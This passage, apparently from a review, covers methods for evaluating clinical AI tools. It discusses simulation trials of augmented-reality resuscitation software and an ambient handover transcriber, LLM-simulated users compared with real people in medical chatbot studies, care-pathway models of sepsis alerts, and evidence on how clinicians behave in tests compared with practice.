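Researchers in Geneva and Calgary ran a trial much like this for a different emergency, using software with fixed rules instead of AI (Siebert, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Augmented Reality–Guided Decision Support in Simulated Pediatric Cardiac Arrest*). They randomly assigned 18 teams to the software or a printed pocket card. Each team had a leader, a nurse who prepared drugs and a nurse who kept the record, and actors filled the other roles.

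In the software group, the recording nurse entered each event on a tablet. The software worked out the next step in the standard resuscitation guidelines and showed it on a large wall screen. The leader and the medication nurse also wore augmented reality headsets, which displayed instructions for their own roles over their view of the room.

A measure of time to treatment needs an exact start and finish. This trial timed teams from when they recognised the cardiac arrest to the end of the first adrenaline injection, and two raters took the times from video. Teams averaged 97 seconds with the software and 114 seconds with the card, a difference of 17 seconds, with a confidence interval from 51 seconds faster to 17 seconds slower with the software. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 35-second improvement, but the teams' times varied far more than expected, so the trial could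 easily have missed a useful gain.

Later doses of adrenaline followed the guidelines more closely with the software than with the card. Patients should get a dose every three to five minutes, and 2 of 19 intervals fell outside that range with the software, compared with 9 of 21 with the card. The software had a four-minute timer for these doses, and an ordinary timer might have done nearly as well.

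Shocks, however, tended to be further off schedule with the software, missing the two-minute intervals by an average of 47 seconds, compared with 26 seconds with the card (p = 0.07). Siebert and colleagues trace this partly to the design. The software prompted a shock at two minutes but didn't prompt anyone to charge the defibrillator 15 to 20 seconds earlier, as experienced teams do. Its countdown may also have started when the nurse tapped the tablet instead of when chest compressions resumed. A clinician testing the software alone at a desk probably wouldn't have noticed either problem.

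### Workload and teamwork scores

In *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork*, Cheng, Manzano and colleagues (2026) used the same trial to measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index. After the scenario, each participant rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The combined score runs from 0 to 100, and Cheng and colleagues call anything above 60 a high workload. Participants also answered the Paas scale, which is one question about mental effort with nine possible answers.

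| Role | Change in task load with the software | Change in mental effort |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | −15.0 (−27.0 to −4.6) | −2.4 (−3.6 to −1.4) |
| Recording nurse | −13.7 (−26.7 to −0.4) | −1.6 (−2.8 to −0.1) |
| Medication nurse | −12.8 (−26.4 to 1.0) | −1.3 (−3.0 to 0.3) |

(95% confidence intervals in brackets.)

The trial by Cheng and colleagues was too small to show that the software helped some roles more than others. They conclude that it reduced workload for the leader and the recording nurse but did not affect the medication nurse. However, the two nurses' task load scores fell by almost the same amount. The interval for the recording nurse just excludes zero, while the interval for the medication nurse just includes it.

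Measuring each role separately was still worthwhile, because a tool can reduce the leader's workload by giving a nurse more to type. That doesn't seem to have happened here, perhaps because the recording nurse would otherwise have been filling in a paper chart. Leaders did rate physical demand about 10 points higher, possibly because they had to turn to look at displays around the room.

Two raters also scored teamwork from video using the Team Emergency Assessment Measure, which has a maximum score of 54. Teams with the software averaged 39.2 and teams with the card 35.8, a difference of 3.4 (0.8 to 5.9). The raters agreed well, but both could see who was wearing a headset. If both expected the technology to help, their scores could be biased even though they agreed.

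The groups may also have prepared differently. Siebert and colleagues say that both groups talked through a practice scenario, while Cheng and colleagues say that only the software group did so and the others spent the time studying the card. If Cheng and colleagues are right, practice could explain some of the software group's lower workload and better teamwork.

### What questionnaires miss

The cardiac arrest teams also rated the software on the User Experience Questionnaire, giving it between 1.7 and 2.3 on all six qualities the questionnaire measures. Those scores are far better than the ketoacidosis chatbot's, even though the teams' shocks tended to be late. People can judge whether a tool was pleasant to use, but they can't easily tell that a shock came 20 seconds late while they were following the tool's instructions.

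Workload scores have a similar weakness. A participant who gives one rating after a 12-minute scenario has to average calm and frantic moments from memory, so the score doesn't show whether workload peaked while someone was calculating a dose. A low score is also ambiguous. Team members may feel less burdened because the tool helped them or because they stopped checking its advice.

Researchers can supplement questionnaires with other measures. In *Assessing Team Performance*, Rider, Williams and colleagues (2024) had staff rate their own teamwork in a simulated emergency and had two independent raters score the video with the same instrument. Comparing the scores can show whether teams overrate themselves. Physical signs of stress, such as heart rate, don't depend on memory, but they don't measure the quality of care. A trial of resuscitation training, *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency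 advanced life support training versus annual full-day training*, cites randomised studies of AI advice in emergency scenarios. In those studies, decisions were more accurate and measured stress was lower, but decisions took longer and one recommendation was potentially unsafe. In a cardiac arrest, the extra time could cancel out the benefit.

### An AI that listens to a handover

Some AI tools work from speech, so staff don't have to type. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, Jalilian, Barra and colleagues (2026) tested one on handovers from the operating room to intensive care, in which the surgical and anaesthetic staff tell the receiving team about the operation, the drugs and the plan. The software, built at the University of California, Los Angeles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, transcribed the conversation, wrote a note and listed any of 38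 checklist items that nobody had mentioned.

Two clinicians first read five scripted handovers aloud and found 18 errors in the notes the software produced, an average of 3.6 per note. Seven were wrong statements, five were omissions, three were facts in the wrong place and three were additions. In one example, the speaker said phenylephrine and the software wrote ephedrine, a different drug that also raises blood pressure. In another, the software changed "minimal" blood loss to "minimal (~50 mL)", a figure that an intensive care nurse reading the note later would have little reason to doubt.

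Ten pairs of medical students and junior residents then each gave one handover with a paper checklist and one with the software, in random order. Average workload scores were 12.9 with paper and 15.8 with the software, a difference of 2.9 (−5.9 to 11.7). On the System Usability Scale, which runs from 0 to 100, paper scored 81.4 and the software 74.3 (p = 0.06). These averages differ by 7.1, which fits the reported interval of −0.6 to 14.8, but the article's text gives the difference as 2.9, the same as for workload.

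Jalilian and colleagues suggest that the tool did not meaningfully change workload, but with 20 participants, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences. It also couldn't show whether the tool makes handovers more complete, because the trainees kept closely to their scripts and mentioned nearly everything anyway.

In the debriefings, trainees described changing how they spoke. One said, "We were more formal because we knew the AI was picking up everything." Another said that being recorded made them think about their words. Such care could make a handover more precise. But one of the teachers interviewed beforehand worried that trainees would not ask questions that might sound stupid, and questions from the receiving team are one way to uncover missing facts.

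The study did not count questions or compare the wording of the two handovers, so it is unclear whether the change helped. Measuring the effect would be awkward because researchers would have to record the paper handovers too, and the recorder might change how people spoke. A hidden recorder would avoid this, if participants agreed beforehand to covert recording at some point in the study. The effect may also fade, since one trainee reported getting used to the software.

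The software made more transcription errors with the trainees' speech than it had with the two clinicians'. One trainee with a foreign accent found that it often got her medical terms wrong. The study took place in a nonclinical room, so it doesn't show how well the software would work with alarms sounding and several people talking at once.

### A session on the ward, step by step

In situ simulation can test this, because the team works in its usual room with its usual equipment. Published in situ tests of AI appear to be rare, but hospitals have used the method for years to check new spaces, equipment and procedures. This is often called translational simulation, which is used to test and improve a service, not only to train its staff. *Moving beyond projects* (Petrosoniak, Tewari and colleagues, 2026) cites projects that shortened the wait for blood transfusion after injury and for clot-dissolving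 drugs after a stroke.

A hospital testing an AI that warns emergency staff about sepsis would first choose an aim that one session can address, such as finding out who notices the warning and how soon the patient then gets antibiotics. At the Toronto hospital network that Petrosoniak and colleagues evaluated, simulation staff hold an intake meeting with the department to agree on the aims, the people needed and each side's tasks. The simulation staff have turned down departments that didn't understand their own problem or couldn't spare anyone to work on it.

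The participants should be whoever is on shift. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* describes a hospital in Norrköping, Sweden, that runs a weekly simulation in the room where it receives real trauma patients, and calls staff to it with the same alert. The 9 to 14 people who come are those carrying the pagers that day, so the organisers can't pick the most enthusiastic staff. In the New Zealand programme studied in *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* (Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues, 2025), everyone plays their normal role, and radiographers and blood bank staff join when the case needs them.

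The organisers then prepare the mannequin's notes, test results and drugs. The New Zealand team clearly labels its imitation blood products so that nobody gives them to a patient. The imaginary patient's electronic record should also be obviously fictitious, and ideally kept in a separate test copy of the hospital's system. Otherwise, a made-up blood result could end up in a real chart, or a made-up prescription could reach the pharmacy. But a test copy may not send warnings to the phones and screens that staff normally use. The organisers have to check this first, or they may blame staff for missing a warning they didn't receive.

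They also need to agree on when to stop. A sensible rule is that the senior nurse can end the session without discussion if a real patient needs the room or the staff. Someone should be ready to clear away the mannequin and every imitation drug. If a session ends early, the organisers should record how far it got and not count the unfinished steps as failures.

During the scenario, an observer records when the warning appears, who first looks at it, whether anyone says it aloud, when the doctor orders antibiotics and when the nurse gives them. These times show where a delay arose, which the total time alone can't show. The New Zealand organisers do not mislead participants or try to provoke errors, which suits a search for faults in the service. A study of over-reliance would have to include deliberately wrong advice from the tool. That is riskier on a ward, because staff who have just seen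 the tool fail on a mannequin may have to use it for a real patient an hour later.

The team discusses the case immediately afterwards. In New Zealand, the organisers ask participants beforehand to think about how their surroundings affect the work, and discuss this again in the debriefing. A nurse might explain that she saw the warning but assumed the doctor had seen it too, which an observer could not have known.

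Finally, someone logs the hazards. Safety researchers call them latent safety threats because they can go unnoticed until something else goes wrong. The review *In Situ Simulation* gives the example of a mislabelled drug on an emergency trolley. Weller and colleagues scored each hazard from 1 to 5 for severity and for likelihood, then multiplied the two scores and counted 20 or more as extreme. If the sepsis warning appeared only on the doctors' screens, a team might give it 4 for each, for a total of 16. The log is of little use unless it also names someone to fix each hazard and a date for checking.

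### Finding hazards and fixing them

These sessions find hazards. In *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest*, Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues staged cardiac arrests without warning the staff and found almost one system error per simulation. They judged that most of these errors would have harmed treatment, for example by delaying it. In New Zealand, 67 half-day courses, each with three simulations, produced a list of 885 hazards, or about 13 per course.

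Fixing the hazards is harder. Weller and colleagues had follow-up reports on 278 of them three months later, and staff had resolved 28%. They had resolved 48% of equipment problems and 42% of problems with the physical environment, but only 12% of teamwork problems. Surprisingly, staff were not clearly more likely to resolve the more dangerous hazards. They had resolved 6 of the 19 extreme risks (32%), compared with 26% of the moderate ones. Interviews suggested that clinicians fix what they control but get stuck when a solution needs another department. The follow-up covered only 20 of the 67 courses. If staff who had made progress were more likely to reply, the true share of hazards resolved is lower than 28%.

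Repeating the simulations can help. *Education alone is rarely enough* describes an emergency department that ran three rounds of ten in situ simulations during the COVID-19 pandemic to make airway procedures safer. The team fixed problems between rounds, and the median hazard score fell from 10.94 in the first round to 4.71 in the third. Equipment problems improved steadily, but communication improved only after the department introduced a system that gave staff protected time to talk. The study had no comparison department, and hospitals everywhere were learning to handle COVID-19, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

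An AI tool is likely to create problems with both equipment and teamwork. A hospital can move a badly placed screen in an afternoon, but getting a team into the habit of saying aloud what the screen shows may take much longer.

A simulation session without problems is weak evidence that a tool is safe. If staff would miss a sepsis warning on one shift in ten, there is about a 35% chance that they would miss none in ten independent sessions (0.9¹⁰). A hospital would need about 29 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one missed warning, and few hospitals could take staff away from patients that often.

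## Replacing people with computer models

Sessions with real staff are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace the people with software. They can use a language model to simulate the patient or the tool's user, or build a computer model of a care pathway in which patients, queues, staff and AI alerts follow programmed rules. Either way, they can run thousands of cases overnight, but the results are only as accurate as their assumptions about how people behave.

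### Chatbots with real and simulated users

An Oxford-led study compared simulated users with real ones. It appeared in 2025 as a preprint, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, and in February 2026 in Nature Medicine. Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. The 1,298 participants were members of the British public, not clinicians. They worked on scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. For each, they had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever sources they would normally use at home.

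The team also ran the scenarios without people. They gave each of the three models the full text, and they had a separate language model play the participant and chat with them. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reports that this simulated user was told to act as a patient, put the case into lay terms, keep its messages short, and avoid using medical knowledge or inventing symptoms.

| Who worked on the scenario | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
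|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | – |
| People with a chatbot | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| People with their usual sources | 47.0% | No worse than people with a chatbot |

A developer who trusted the simulated users would have wrongly concluded that the chatbots helped. Compared with people using their usual sources, the simulated users scored about 14 points higher, at 60.7%, but real people using a chatbot scored at least 12 points lower.

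### Why the simulated users did too well

Given the whole scenario, GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. In conversations with participants, it suggested one 65.7% of the time, and participants included one in their final answers at most 34.5% of the time. About half of the drop therefore came before the chatbot suggested a relevant condition, and about half after.

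The early loss came partly from what people typed. One participant with the gallstones scenario described stomach pain and vomiting after a takeaway but didn't say where the pain was, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. The chatbots' advice also depended on wording. Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026) describes two participants who reported symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One wrote of the "worst headache ever" and was correctly told to go to hospital, while the other wrote of a "terrible" headache and was told to lie down in a dark room.

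The later loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions, and only about a third of those that participants adopted were correct. Blackburn (2025), in *Bot-ched advice*, reports that the right diagnosis often came up during a conversation, but the participant had dropped it by the end.

A simulated user is likely to avoid both leaving out important details and misinterpreting the chatbot's reply. The published prompt told it to simplify the scenario but didn't tell it to omit anything, whereas a person may forget to mention where a pain is or not realise that the location matters. The simulated user also had to pick a diagnosis from the chatbot's reply. It was told not to use medical knowledge, but that instruction doesn't remove the knowledge from a language model. Researchers could find out which problem matters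 more by having people write the messages and a language model interpret the replies, then doing the reverse.

The simulated users reproduced part of the difficulty. They lost 34 points when moving from the full text to a conversation, compared with about 60 for real people.

The human results also have limits. Participants were acting out somebody else's illness, and Ethan Goh of Stanford University notes in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may ask differently about their own health. OpenAI told CNA that its current models are much better at health questions than the one in the study. A newer chatbot that asks where the pain is could well recover some of the early loss, which would help real users without making simulated users more realistic.

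The same pattern appears outside medicine. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, all served by the same AI agent. The simulated customers tended to give more details at once and complained less. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. GPT-5.1 also rated the agent more favourably than people did, by 18% of the scale overall, so simulated users are also a poor replacement for people in answering usability questionnaires.

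Zhou and colleagues instructed one model to behave more like a person when simulating users on 50 tasks. Some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### Matching simulated people to real ones

Several 2026 projects have tried to make simulated patients more realistic, but they define realism very differently. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) checked simulated patients against their own scripts. A language model judged that 96.6% of the 8,210 medical facts they stated were accurate. This suggests that the simulated patients rarely invented symptoms, but it doesn't show that real patients would have mentioned those facts.

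*VeriSim* (2026) makes simulated patients communicate less clearly. The diagnostic score of Meditron-70B, a medical language model, fell from 78.4 with clear patients to 62.8 with unclear ones, and that of the smaller BioMistral-7B fell from 64.2 to 41.8. Such a test can show which model's score falls more when patients are vague. But researchers can raise or lower the scores just by changing how vague the simulated patients are, so to predict a score in practice, they need to know how vague real patients are.

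Asking doctors whether simulated patients seem real is only a partial check on their realism. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared replies from two simulated patients, an original and a vaguer one, in 41 dialogues. They preferred the vaguer patient in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, but they agreed with one another little more than chance would predict.

Comparing simulated patients with records of real ones is a stronger check. *A Proactive Multi-Agent Dialogue Framework for Assessing Social Language Disorder Traits* (2026) tested simulated patients for autism assessments by repeatedly holding back one real case and comparing the simulation with it. The simulator met every threshold the researchers had set in advance for how often particular language traits appeared and how close its answers were in meaning to real ones. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026)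 matched simulated counselling clients to the mix of actions that real clients take. Its researchers use the simulator to compare counselling methods but do not treat the results as direct evidence of clinical effectiveness. Because privacy rules make real patient records hard to get, *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses conversations with people playing patients as its reference, so it checks one simulation against another.

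Simulated clinicians would matter more for studies of over-reliance, but very few published studies seem to have calibrated them against real clinicians' responses to AI advice. The closest evidence is about laypeople. In the Rel-A.I. experiment, 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer to a question and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. For college mathematics, they relied on confidently worded answers 90.1% of the time and on hesitant ones 14.6% of the time. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, put the same 90 questions to openly available language models.

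The best of these models missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average, twice the 11-point drop in accuracy that a biased model caused in the Michigan experiment with hospital clinicians. The best model also poorly predicted how reliance differed between subjects such as law and mathematics. Its average error was 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6. Larger and newer models might do better, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models do not reliably simulate users more faithfully.

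Researchers could calibrate simulated clinicians on existing experiments, such as the 41,000 decisions that Berger and colleagues combined, and test them on a study left out of the calibration. Most of those decisions came from people who weren't clinicians, so there would be little data on the group being simulated. A simulated clinician that matched past behaviour with one tool could still fail to predict how clinicians would respond to a tool that makes a different kind of error.

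### A care pathway in a computer

The other substitute simulates the flow of patients and work, without conversation. A modeller writes rules for when patients arrive, how long each step takes, who is free to do it and what happens after an AI alert. Discrete-event simulation is a common form. The program jumps from one event to the next, such as an arrival, an alert or a dose, and tracks who is waiting.

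Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small emergency department sees 2,300 patients in a 30-day month, 100 of them with sepsis. One doctor is always on duty and spends an average of 15 minutes on each patient. The AI raises an alert for 80 of the patients with sepsis and for 120 without it. A patient with sepsis normally gets antibiotics three hours after arriving, but gets them after one hour if the doctor acts on an alert. Each alert the doctor acts on, right or wrong, takes another 15 minutes.

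For a department this simple, a standard formula can replace the simulation. If arrivals are random and the length of consultations varies widely, then

average wait = average time per task × b / (1 − b)

where b is the share of the time that the doctor is busy. Without alerts, the doctor works 575 of the month's 720 hours, so b is about 0.80 and the average wait is 59 minutes. If the doctor acts on all 200 alerts, that adds 50 hours, b rises to about 0.87, and the wait rises to 99 minutes.

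| Share of alerts acted on | Patients with sepsis treated sooner | Hours of delay avoided | Average wait for the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 59 minutes |
| 20% | 16 | 32 | 65 minutes |
| 60% | 48 | 96 | 79 minutes |
| 100% | 80 | 160 | 99 minutes |

(For simplicity, the usual three hours to antibiotics stay fixed as the queue grows.)

The AI is equally accurate in every row. The predicted benefit rises from zero to 160 hours, and the predicted harm to everyone else in the queue rises with it, only because the number in the first column changes. The modeller has to get that number from another source.

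A single figure for the share of alerts a doctor acts on may not be enough, either. If the doctor acts on half of all alerts and can't tell correct ones from false ones, 40 patients with sepsis get earlier treatment. If the doctor instead acts on 80% of correct alerts and 30% of false ones, the total is still 100 alerts and the queue is the same, but 64 patients get earlier treatment. Experiments with planted errors can measure these two rates separately.

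### How often researchers use pathway models

*In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Dorosan et al., 2026) reviews this method. A May 2023 search found at least 886 studies that proposed a decision-support tool, but only 21 (2.4%) tested the tool in a model of a care pathway. The share may be higher now, since 17 of the 21 were published in 2019 or later.

Nineteen of the 21 studies predicted patient outcomes, such as deaths or length of stay. Ten predicted effects on how the service ran, such as delays, and six predicted costs. None predicted staff outcomes, such as workload or burnout. Dorosan and colleagues call this a critical gap and suggest programming each alert as an extra task, then counting the overtime, queues and ignored alerts that follow. That would work for the 50 extra hours in the example. To predict burnout, a modeller would also need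 studies of staff that show how much extra work exhausts people.

The assumptions also mostly left out staff. Only five studies included anything about them, such as how many patients they could handle, and only two of those included the chance that staff see an alert and act on it. When a pathway model leaves out that chance, the modeller has usually assumed, in effect, that everyone follows the tool.

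This matters more when researchers use the pathway model to tune the tool itself, as eight of the 21 studies did. Suppose the sepsis AI has a more sensitive setting that catches 90 patients instead of 80 but raises 410 false alarms instead of 120. If staff act on 60% of alerts at either setting, the sensitive one looks better, with 54 patients treated sooner instead of 48. But if the extra false alarms reduce that share to 40%, only 36 are treated sooner. A modeller who assumed a constant 60% would build the worse setting into the tool.

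Dorosan and colleagues recommend checking pathway models against past patient records. This is a good test of the rules for arrivals, queues and treatment times, but it can't test how people respond to a new alert, because nobody in those records received one.

### Dividing the work between models and people

Pathway models work well for questions about capacity, such as whether a hospital has enough intensive care beds for the patients an AI would send there. They can also be used to calculate what share of correct alerts staff must act on to reach a goal. If the hospital in the example wants at least 40 patients a month to get earlier antibiotics, staff have to act on at least half of the correct alerts. A simulation with real staff can then test whether they do. Testing against a clear threshold takes fewer sessions than an open-ended study would.

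Simulated users help developers find faults before running a study with people. A developer can describe the same headache in 200 ways and see how often the advice changes. A chatbot that does badly with a simulated patient who states every symptom clearly will probably do no better with a real one. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it of how the chatbot will do with real patients, as the Oxford results show.

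Researchers need to test real clinicians to learn how often they notice an alert, follow a wrong one or stop checking after a month of good advice. To keep the cost down, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many versions of a tool with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the versions rank in the same order. For a clinical tool, the tasks given to people should include cases where the AI is wrong, because no simulated clinician has yet been shown to respond to such cases as a real one would.

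## Why behaviour on test cases differs from behaviour in practice

Clinicians may also treat a test case differently from a patient. The most direct evidence comes from studies without AI that compared decisions in tests with decisions in practice. The results conflict. In one study, radiologists were more accurate at work than in the laboratory. In another, health workers who avoided harmful treatments on paper often gave them to actors they took for real clients.

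### The same mammograms at work and in the laboratory

For *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread screening mammograms that they had already read at work, mixed with others that none of them had read. Each time, the radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and their performance varied less from one radiologist to another in the clinic (p < 0.01).

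In the laboratory, the radiologists caught a smaller share of cancers than in practice and also cleared a smaller share of healthy women. If they had only become more willing to recall women, they would have caught more cancers, so they seem to have become worse at telling the two groups apart. Many people had expected the opposite, according to *Systematic review* (Boone, Halligan and colleagues, 2011), which looked for every study of how test conditions affect the reading of medical images. A laboratory seems to offer easier conditions, with no phone calls and plenty of disease to find. *Imaging Technology and Practice Assessments* (Gur, 2009) reports that readers performed consistently whichever rating scale they used, so an unfamiliar answer form is unlikely to explain the difference.

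Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Ten expert readers in New South Wales each reread up to 200 mammograms that they had reported one to five years earlier. Five did this twice, once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory with similar equipment, with each woman's previous mammograms for comparison. The other five read in the laboratory without the previous mammograms.

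The researchers measured agreement between readings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. For two readings, W is roughly (1 + r) / 2, where r is the rank correlation, a measure of how similarly the readings rank the cases by suspicion. Two unrelated readings therefore have a W of about 0.5, which can make weak agreement look strong. The last column below converts each W into r.

| Readings compared | W | Approximate rank correlation |
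|---|---|---|
| Clinical report and test at the workplace | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Clinical report and laboratory test | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Clinical report and laboratory test without previous mammograms | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| The same laboratory test taken twice | 0.77 | 0.54 |

These correlations are modest, but so is the one in the bottom row, which comes from five other readers who took the same test twice. Much of the disagreement between test and clinic therefore seems to come from readers' ordinary inconsistency on difficult images.

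Where the test takes place seems to matter little, since results were almost the same in the workplace and the laboratory. Similarly, *Radiologist Self-training* compared 562 test readings by 335 Australian radiologists and found no significant difference between those done at workshops and those done at work.

Soh and colleagues found that readers tended to do better in the test than in the clinic, apparently because they caught more cancers. The researchers suggest that national limits on recall rates may have made readers more reluctant to recall women in the clinic. But if that were the reason, readers should also have recalled more healthy women in the test, and they recalled hardly any more.

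The choice of cases may be a better explanation. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers that reader had caught in the clinic and ten they had missed, so clinical sensitivity on these cases was close to 50% by design. Screening radiologists normally catch far more than half of cancers, so almost any second attempt would look like an improvement. When the five other readers took a test built from the cancers one colleague had caught and missed, their median sensitivity was 70% both times.

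Boone and colleagues screened 11,247 abstracts and found only three studies that compared readings in the laboratory with readings in the clinic, too few to pool as they had hoped. In all three, performance was better in the clinic.

### Individual radiologists' test scores and clinical records

A test could misjudge average performance and still rank doctors in the right order. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) checked this with 83 US radiologists in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*. Each read one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them read a fifth set about two years later. The researchers compared the test scores with each radiologist's record in practice.

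Across all the sets, the rank correlation was 0.15 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.36) and 0.14 for specificity (−0.03 to 0.30). The correlation for sensitivity was higher, at 0.46 (0.16 to 0.69), for sets with 15 cancers, many of them hard to see. It was close to zero for sets with 30 cancers. The team compared many combinations, so luck may have contributed to the best result.

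Earlier studies that Miglioretti and colleagues review found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6 between test and clinical performance on some measures and none on others. Soh's group later studied 20 readers and found that their test results correlated with several clinical measures at 0.30 to 0.57, but their specificity in the test did not. Rutter and Taplin found a correlation of 0.41 for specificity and no evidence of one for sensitivity.

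Chance alone would keep these correlations low. The US radiologists had each seen an average of only 26 women with cancer in the three years before the first test. With so few cases, the standard error of a radiologist's clinical sensitivity is about 7 percentage points. For sensitivity on a test with 15 cancers, it is about 11 points. Even if skill carried over perfectly from test to clinic, the two rankings of radiologists would differ a lot. Still, a hospital shouldn't use a short test with planted errors to decide which of its doctors can safely work with an AI tool.

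Comparisons between two ways of working may carry over to practice better than an individual's score does. *The Reproducibility of Changes in Diagnostic Figures of Merit* combined 20 studies of new breast-imaging methods, some done in laboratories and some in clinics. It compared changes in the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a healthy one. The relative change from the old method to the new was fairly consistent between laboratory and clinic, but changes in the false-positive rate were not.

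This is encouraging for reader studies that compare doctors with and without AI, provided that researchers report how well doctors separate diseased from healthy cases, as well as how many cases they flag. But the evidence comes from studies that compared imaging methods. The effects of AI advice may not carry over to practice in the same way, because a doctor can follow the advice or reject it.

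### Written cases and unannounced actors

To study treatment decisions, researchers can send clinicians standardized patients, who are actors trained to present the same symptoms to every clinician. If the actors come unannounced, clinicians don't know which of their patients are real.

In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), Peabody and colleagues used such actors to check whether written cases accurately measure the quality of care for four common outpatient conditions. They then ran a larger study, *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (2004), at two veterans' medical centres and two private ones. UCSF (2004), Peabody's university, reports that physicians scored 73% for quality of care with the actors, 68% on written versions of the same cases and 63% when the researchers judged the visits from medical records.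 Scores on written cases were closer than those from records to the scores with actors at every site and at every level of training.

These results are good evidence that written cases can measure a group's average quality of care to within a few points. They are weaker evidence about ordinary practice, because the physicians had agreed to see actors at some point and may have been watching for them. The studies also didn't involve AI, so they don't show whether a doctor who rejects bad AI advice in a written case would reject it in a clinic.

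*The know-do gap in quality of health care* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) found a much larger difference between what health practitioners said they would do and what they did. It studied 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, India, where most have no formal medical training. When interviewed about a written case of childhood diarrhoea, 20.9% prescribed a potentially harmful treatment. When unannounced actors presented the case in practice, 71.9% did. Practitioners also asked more diagnostic questions in the interviews than in practice.

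The practitioners' knowledge was therefore much better than the care they gave, which researchers call the know-do gap. They could have given the right treatment, oral rehydration salts, which *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2024) describes as low-cost and widely available. They may have believed that parents wanted something stronger, or may have earned more by selling it, and neither would affect their answers in an interview.

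### Why the findings point in different directions

Tests remove some things that help clinicians and some things that get in their way. Radiologists may perform worse in a laboratory because they have less information and less reason to concentrate. A practitioner performs better in an interview because there is no customer to please. A test will probably reveal a lack of knowledge if that is the main obstacle to good care, but it will make care look better than it is if the main obstacle is something the test leaves out.

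Researchers also count mistakes less completely in a clinic than in a test. In a test, they know about every cancer, but in a clinic they may never learn of one that the radiologist missed, or may learn of it only after the study's cut-off, which was 12 months for Miglioretti and colleagues. This makes clinical sensitivity look better than it is, and could explain part of why it was higher than test sensitivity in some comparisons.

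There is no standard correction for predicting behaviour in live care from simulation results. The likely direction of the error depends on which differences between the two settings matter most for the decision in question.

### Rare disease and rare mistakes

Screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The proportion in a typical enriched case set is dozens of times as high.

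*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) measured the effect at an urban hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test. Miglioretti and colleagues report that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the test, but caution that the two settings also differed in other ways.

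*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a non-medical experiment in which people searched images for a target and only the target's frequency changed. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Other results seem to conflict with this. Boone and colleagues describe a study in which six doctors found 60% of blood clots in the lungs when a fifth of the scans had one, and 75% when three-fifths did. But when 14 readers looked at sets of chest X-rays in which 2% to 28% were abnormal, the frequency of abnormal X-rays made no significant difference to the area under the curve.

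These findings fit together if the main effect of rarity is that people need more evidence before they say something is wrong. They then miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms, but their ability to tell diseased from healthy cases, which the area under the curve measures, stays about the same. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports a similar pattern in a simulation of screening. When researchers added fake targets to make targets seem more common, people found more targets, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled.

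The same effect could apply to AI mistakes. A clinician who has seen two wrong recommendations in the last six may reject the next recommendation on a faint suspicion, while one who has seen none in the last 200 may need much stronger evidence. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments above made disease or targets rare, not bad advice.

### No consequences for a patient

Boone and colleagues suggest that radiologists might take less care in a laboratory partly because no patient's treatment depends on their answers, although they found no research that tested this.

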